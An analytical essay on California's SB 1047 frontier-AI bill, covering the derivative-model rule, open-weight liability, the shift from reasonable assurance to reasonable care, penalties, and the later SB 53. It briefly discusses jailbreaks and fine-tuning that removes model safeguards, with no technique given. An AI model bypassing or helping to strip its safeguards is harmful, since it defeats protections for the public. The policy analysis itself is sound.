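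The calculation leaves out two limits in the bill. The $500 million figure for cyberattacks applied only to attacks on critical infrastructure, and only to damage from one incident or several related ones. Ordinary fraud by thousands of unconnected criminals meets neither condition, so Pope's case would instead have had to count as a threat of "comparable severity". Mowshowitz replied that this phrase couldn't mean any $500 million of damage, or the legislature would have had no reason to list specific kinds of harm. The comparison was also supposed to exclude crimes that the model hadn't made easier. He still thought the worry reasonable enough to suggest clearer wording, and the comparison also had a flaw.

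Mowshowitz used two imaginary companies, Acme and Zenith, to explain why the comparison excluded every covered model. Their models are equally good at attacking infrastructure. If the test were only whether criminals needed a particular company's model, Acme could say they would have used Zenith's, and Zenith could say the reverse. Excluding all covered models prevents both excuses. But it also means that once most office software runs on covered models, a gang's use of one for payroll would count as making its crimes easier.

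Mowshowitz proposed comparing each model with covered models already known to be safe. If a criminal used a model to manage payroll but could have done so just as well with a safe one, that use would not count against the developer. If Acme's and Zenith's models were equally useful for an attack, either both would be hazardous or neither would. Judging the models in order of release would usually determine which, since the first could be compared only with earlier models.

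Mowshowitz hoped the same change would resolve a case raised by Charles Foster, another critic of the derivative rule. Developer A releases a safe model, B releases an unsafe one, and C cheaply combines them. Foster thought A was obviously not at fault. Mowshowitz agreed, and reasoned that A would not be held responsible if C could have used some other safe model instead.

The June amendments adopted something close to his baseline by comparing each model with what a criminal could do using models that qualified for the limited duty exemption or weren't covered at all. Mowshowitz wrote that this directly addressed his concern. About two weeks later, the Assembly committee abolished the exemption and removed the comparison, on the ground that it excused too much. For example, the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree could point out that a person could have done the same with a knife.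 The committee replaced the comparison with an exception for harm from publicly accessible information. It admitted this was imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from an advanced AI.

In August the legislature restored a broader test of the developer's contribution. A harm now counted as critical only if the model had "caused or materially enabled" it and the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had done so too. Calvin says the original developer wouldn't be responsible if a criminal modified a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The legislature also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model hadn't materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm. That protects Foster's developer A, unless its model contributed substantially.

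Pope's email fraud was now even further outside the bill, because the cyberattack clause required a model to carry out an attack on critical infrastructure or give "precise instructions" for one. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Dean Ball objected that users could already trick nearly all models into giving such instructions, depending on how a court interpreted "precise". He was right that the word was vague, but there was no critical harm unless an attack followed and caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

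The new information exception covered information an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model. Calvin explained that a model could still be at fault for assembling obscure virology papers into a plan for a bioweapon, even if every paper was public. One reader of Mowshowitz's Guide wanted the exception to include anything a human expert could provide, at least for cyberattacks, since people already know how to write computer viruses. The bill's wording would have counted that knowledge against a model if only specialists could get it elsewhere.

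The Guide said that a model had not materially enabled a harm if the criminal had "alternative means". The bill didn't define the phrase, and the unsigned summary says only that judges often ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. If another covered model counts as an alternative, Acme and Zenith can blame each other again. The exception for information prevents this by ignoring information that other covered models could have supplied, but the courts would have to decide the question for an attack that a model carries out by itself.

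### Safeguards that anyone can remove

None of these changes settled whether a developer should be held responsible for cheap modifications that remove a model's safeguards. Opponents had a strong case that it shouldn't. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng (2024) compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor makers were liable for the bombs, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He thought that safety is a property of applications and that regulators should focus on those. He added that nobody knew how to stop users of an open model from fine-tuning its safeguards away, so the bill demanded something practically impossible.

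Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, likewise called models general-purpose tools and urged lawmakers to regulate their use rather than their development. He feared the bill would discourage openness and catch well-intentioned developers. The programmer John Pressman argued that any technology used widely enough will eventually contribute to $500 million of harm, so a fixed limit on harm also limits usefulness. He wanted a model's benefits weighed against the damage.

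Ball made the fullest version of the case after the August amendments. He asked readers to imagine a 1984 law holding computer manufacturers responsible for major harms committed with their machines. He credited much of the success of open-source software to licences that waive liability for developers, whether lone programmers or huge companies. Under the bill, an open-weight developer would have to take reasonable steps against dangerous fine-tunes by strangers, even if those steps made the model worse for everyone else. Ball complained that the bill ignored this trade-off. He also expected opponents of open models to use developers' mandatory risk statements against them.

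Mowshowitz answered that if a modification is cheap, that is a reason to hold the original developer responsible. He discussed an example from Nick Moran, who had compared releasing a model to selling a blank book. In the example, a developer leaves chemistry out of its training data, and somebody then fine-tunes the model on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz argued that nearly all the work of producing a real book is in the writing, whereas if a small fine-tune is enough to produce a useful weapons adviser, most of the work was already in the model. He would accept the comparison only if the fine-tuning cost about as much as the original training. He also wanted to know how much the model helped someone who already had the manuals.

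Mowshowitz told open-weight developers to assume that a malicious user would first remove the safeguards, and to test their models without them. If a model was still not dangerous, they could release it. If it was dangerous and no reasonable precaution would help, the Guide advised Meta to solve the problem or find another business model. He thought that if developers' responsibility ended once someone modified a model, open-weight developers would never be responsible for anything.

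Mowshowitz wrote openly in May that the bill could one day put a practical cap on the capabilities of open-weight models, at some unknown level above GPT-4, while closed models with better safeguards went further. Ball had accused the bill's supporters of hiding this prospect.

Ng's motor analogy is a better argument against the spring text than against the August one. A motor adds little to a bomb that its builder couldn't buy elsewhere, so its maker would hardly have "materially enabled" the explosion. A model that supplied the missing expertise would be different, and it was an empirical question whether open models would soon do that. Ball granted that if they became dangerous enough, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to respond. He didn't believe they had, and wanted policy to react to known facts. That rule is reasonable for products a company can recall, but a developer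 can't recall released weights, so the facts may arrive too late. This is a good reason to test such models before release, even if most prove harmless.

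## From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Until August, a developer's SSP had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer wouldn't produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The phrase comes from auditing. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill explained it only as something short of "full certainty or practical certainty", which left developers guessing how much certainty would be enough.

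### Jailbreaks

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued in the spring that no developer could give this assurance in good faith. Users could bypass the safeguards of every leading model with "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, and nobody knew how to prevent them. She thought the requirement was so strict that legislators would do better to abandon the bill or ban training covered models.

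In May, Mowshowitz argued, as he did for open-weight models, that developers should test a model as if its safeguards were gone. He believed he could have given reasonable assurance for every model then available to the public, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. For the next generation, he wanted outside evaluators and experts in the relevant fields to test jailbroken versions. He thought a developer that could no longer give the assurance should hold the model back or release it in a more controlled way.

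This works for models that are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Once a model is capable of one, its developer has to rely on safeguards, and Taylor's objection applies in full. Mowshowitz more or less accepted that, and saw it as a reason not to release the model. In the Guide he called the claim that reasonable assurance is impossible "moot and false". He argued that people had mistaken reasonable assurance for proof that nothing would go wrong. That is a good reply to those people, but Taylor's objection was that developers lacked the evidence even for high confidence.

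### Anthropic's July letter

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it didn't support the bill but would if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed. It mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state seek large penalties over an inadequate SSP before anything had gone wrong, when nobody knew what an adequate one looked like. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A new state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong things.

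Anthropic wanted the law to punish actual catastrophes instead. Companies would have to publish an SSP, but they would decide what went into it, and before any catastrophe the state would mostly check that companies were honest. If a catastrophe happened and a poor SSP had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic agreed that a laptop manufacturer shouldn't be liable for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent it. It thought AI was different, since developers can train a model to avoid destructive behaviour.

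The table sets Anthropic's main requests against the bill as the legislature passed it.

| Anthropic's request | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored SSPs, false statements about them and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: fines for unsafe development now required harm or imminent risk, but the state could still seek an injunction over any violation |
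| Count the quality of the SSP when judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over its main tasks |
| Drop uniform pricing of computing power and models | Yes |
| Drop perjury and other criminal penalties | Yes |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: a $10 million floor, with no 10% rule |
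| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Partly: lighter duties for contractors, but employees could still report dangers from any model |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | Partly: the text stopped naming deletion, but didn't mention secure storage |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No, the limit stayed at 72 hours |
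| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from critical harm | No |

In *AI #78* (August 2024), one of his weekly round-ups, Mowshowitz counted three of six major requests as granted outright and two as mostly granted. Of nine minor requests, he counted five as granted or nearly so and three as partly granted. He was slightly generous, since he credited the bill with a national security exception and a secure-storage option that are not in the text that passed. He defended two of the refusals, because he thought the customer checks were worth keeping and the 72-hour reporting deadline matched the existing one for cybersecurity incidents.

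He thought no company could realistically have expected more at that stage, and called on Anthropic to support the bill publicly. If it stayed neutral, he would be disappointed and trust it less. If it opposed the bill, he would regard its policy work as untrustworthy and opposed to safety.

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's own version. It thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs but wasn't certain, and it did not ask him to sign. The state could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred. The Government Operations Agency, which had taken over the Frontier Model Division's work, could also issue binding rules for auditors, who would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic worried that these rules could bring back prescriptive standards, but it expected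 the burden to be manageable if officials showed restraint.

Removing the Frontier Model Division also had a drawback. Calvin lists three of its tasks that moved to an existing agency: updating the compute thresholds, regulating auditors and issuing safety guidance, which was optional for developers. Mowshowitz had wanted the division because he thought the government badly needed people who understood frontier models, and giving the agency a few more tasks was a weaker way to get them.

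### What reasonable care requires

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care shifted the standard from the strength of a developer's evidence of safety to the developer's conduct. A company could meet the new standard with imperfect safeguards if it had taken the precautions a careful developer would take. The bill separately prohibited release while an unreasonable risk remained.

Mowshowitz stressed in the Guide that reasonable care balances costs against benefits. A well-known way to express this balance is the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

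*B* < *P* × *L*

If the precaution would reduce the chance of harm without eliminating it, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose an extra round of testing and repairs costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $500 million cyberattack from 1% to 0.4%. The extra round would prevent an expected $3 million of harm (0.006 × $500 million), so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. If it cost $4 million, skipping it would be reasonable.

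But nobody knows these probabilities for a new model. One expert might think the testing lowers the risk by a full percentage point, making it worth $5 million, while another thinks it lowers the risk by a tenth of that, making it worth $500,000. They would disagree about whether the developer was negligent, and nobody could settle the matter before the trial. Jurors don't normally do this calculation either. Larger harms make the decision easier. If the attack could kill a thousand people, and a court valued each life at $13 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, the $2 million would be worth spending to reduce the risk by about one in 6,500.

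The burden of a precaution can include making a model less useful. This gave Mowshowitz a good reply to Dean Ball, who had complained that the bill ignored the trade-off between safety and usefulness for open-weight models. Mowshowitz was less convincing when he contrasted reasonable care with the nuclear power rule that radiation exposure be as low as reasonably achievable. The American definition of that rule requires operators to consider the economics, though he said the rule doesn't balance costs against benefits.

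The Guide also quotes a legal dictionary that calls reasonable care a "subjective test". Courts generally treat it as an objective one, asking what a careful person would have done. In May, Mowshowitz had described a good-faith attempt at reasonable precautions as a complete defence. Under the August text, a developer that made an honest but incompetent attempt could have lost in court.

Section 22606 of the final bill from the California Legislature gave courts four considerations, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

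- the quality of the developer's SSP
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
- whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to the SSPs of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

Mowshowitz acknowledged a worry about comparing a developer with its peers, since the whole industry's normal practice might be reckless. Under negligence law, a company can be liable even if it followed normal practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although radios weren't yet standard on tugs. He reasoned that an entire industry can lag behind what prudence requires. But a jury would find it harder to decide what all the leading AI companies should have done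 than to decide whether a tug needed a radio.

### Whether the duty already existed

Mowshowitz argued that developers already owed everybody reasonable care under the common law, so the new standard shouldn't frighten them. He told the bill's opponents that what they wanted to do was either already illegal or would remain legal.

Andreessen Horowitz had argued before the amendments that existing liability was much narrower. Contracts govern most use of software, and California courts bar negligence claims for purely economic loss where a contract covers the matter. That rule wouldn't protect a developer whose model helped to injure strangers, since they have no contract with the developer and their loss is physical. But the firm had a point about purely economic harm. A cyberattack can cost businesses $500 million in lost trade without physical damage, and California's rule can bar negligence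 claims for such losses even without a contract. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a large gas leak recover lost income through negligence claims. The bill also voided contract terms that waived a developer's liability under it or shifted that liability to users.

A more general problem with the dilemma is that negligence law gives victims a claim only after they have suffered harm. If a company releases a model carelessly and nobody is harmed, nobody can sue it for negligence. Under SB 1047, the release itself could have been a violation, which the Attorney General could ask a court to stop. The Guide does list changes to existing law, such as the Attorney General's power to sue and the written record that an SSP would give plaintiffs. Anthropic's July description of the bill as mostly "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law" seems more accurate than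 the claim that the duty already existed.

Mowshowitz also thought there was no better standard. He mentioned strict liability, government checklists and expert panels, and assumed his readers wanted none of them. Some legal scholars do want strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was. Gabriel Weil argued for it in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), partly because a negligence claim has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model safe, there may be no such precaution. Anthropic's August letter suggested other possibilities, including regulation through insurance and private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes. Mowshowitz dismissed the alternatives too quickly, but strict liability would hardly have appealed to the companies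 that found reasonable care too burdensome.

### Fines, injunctions and damages

Before August, the bill let the Attorney General seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, whether or not the violation had hurt anyone. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The August amendments kept the percentages but limited when they applied. The state could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and its legal fees.

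The Guide's short summary understates when the state could fine a developer. It limits fines to violations that caused or materially enabled critical harm, and says the state could otherwise only seek an injunction. The clause that Mowshowitz quotes further down also allows fines for violations that cause death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft of property, or that pose an imminent risk to public safety. If a developer neglected its cybersecurity duties and a thief stole the model as a result, the state could have sought a fine even if no one died and the damage was below $500 million. Elsewhere in the Guide, Mowshowitz correctly writes that fines required actual harm or imminent risk.

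Cloud providers and auditors faced separate fines that didn't depend on harm. These started at $50,000 and were capped at $10 million for related violations. Mowshowitz noticed that the fines were small next to a $100 million training run and worried that some companies might just pay them.

Injunctions were the main tool left for acting early against a developer. Calvin notes that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a high bar. Anthropic still saw room for overreach, because the power to seek injunctions covered every duty in the bill.

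### Penalties that come too late

Others thought the amendments had gutted the bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), who run the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that had admired the original bill, wrote in *California SB 1047* that the Attorney General could now sue only after harm. They compared the new approach to holding an oil company accountable for negligent drilling only after a disastrous spill. They overlooked injunctions and the fines for imminent risk. The AI researcher Gary Marcus made a similar complaint and predicted that very rich companies would make "mincemeat" of the reasonable-care standard.

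Even with those corrections, a law that relies mainly on liability gives companies too little reason to prevent disasters they couldn't pay for. A company worth $5 billion, for example, can't pay for $50 billion of damage. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell found that regulation works better when the people who cause harm couldn't pay for it or might escape a lawsuit, while liability works better when they understand the risks better than a regulator does. Anthropic's July letter relied on the argument that developers understand the risks better. Both considerations apply to frontier AI, but the limits of lawsuits seem more important for the very worst outcomes, since nobody may be left to sue.

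Mowshowitz raised the same worries in the Guide and conceded that the bill was weaker than he wanted. But he argued that it would still provide visibility, which he thought the country needed most. Critics could read a company's safety plan, find its flaws and raise the alarm, and the Attorney General could go to court if the danger was serious enough.

However, he overstated how much the public would see. In his summary, he wrote that developers would have to publish their test results and risk assessments. The bill as passed required them to publish redacted versions of the SSP and the annual audit report. They only had to record and keep their test results, and they had to send their risk assessments to the Attorney General. He correctly wrote "record" in his clause-by-clause reading. The public would have learned a good deal about companies' plans but might have struggled to tell how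 a particular model had performed.

### After the veto

In August 2024, Mowshowitz wrote that he saw no plausible way that rejecting SB 1047 would make a better bill likely later. After vetoing the bill, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. Wiener then turned its recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

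SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. These duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenues above $500 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published, and had to meet a reasonable-care standard | Published, with no set standard |
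| Results of risk assessments | Sent to the Attorney General | Published in summary for each new model |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million |

SB 53 closely resembles the first half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Companies decide what goes into their plans, the state punishes false statements about them, and companies must report incidents within 15 days. The law omits the other half of the proposal, which was liability for a catastrophe that a poor plan helped to cause. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", although it had thought the final SB 1047 was probably worth having.

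Whether Mowshowitz's forecast held up depends on what counts as a better bill. He wanted a stronger law than SB 1047, and by that measure he was right, since SB 53 has no audits, no duty of care and a fine too small to matter much to a frontier developer. For people who wanted transparency with few other obligations, the veto did lead to a better bill. SB 53 even makes developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, which improves on SB 1047 in the respect Mowshowitz cared about most. He had also warned that waiting could mean a much harsher law written after a crisis, but SB 53 is milder and didn't follow one.

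In its August 2024 letter, signed by chief executive Dario Amodei, Anthropic suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once industry practices were better established. When it endorsed SB 53 a year later, Anthropic added that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as AI advanced.
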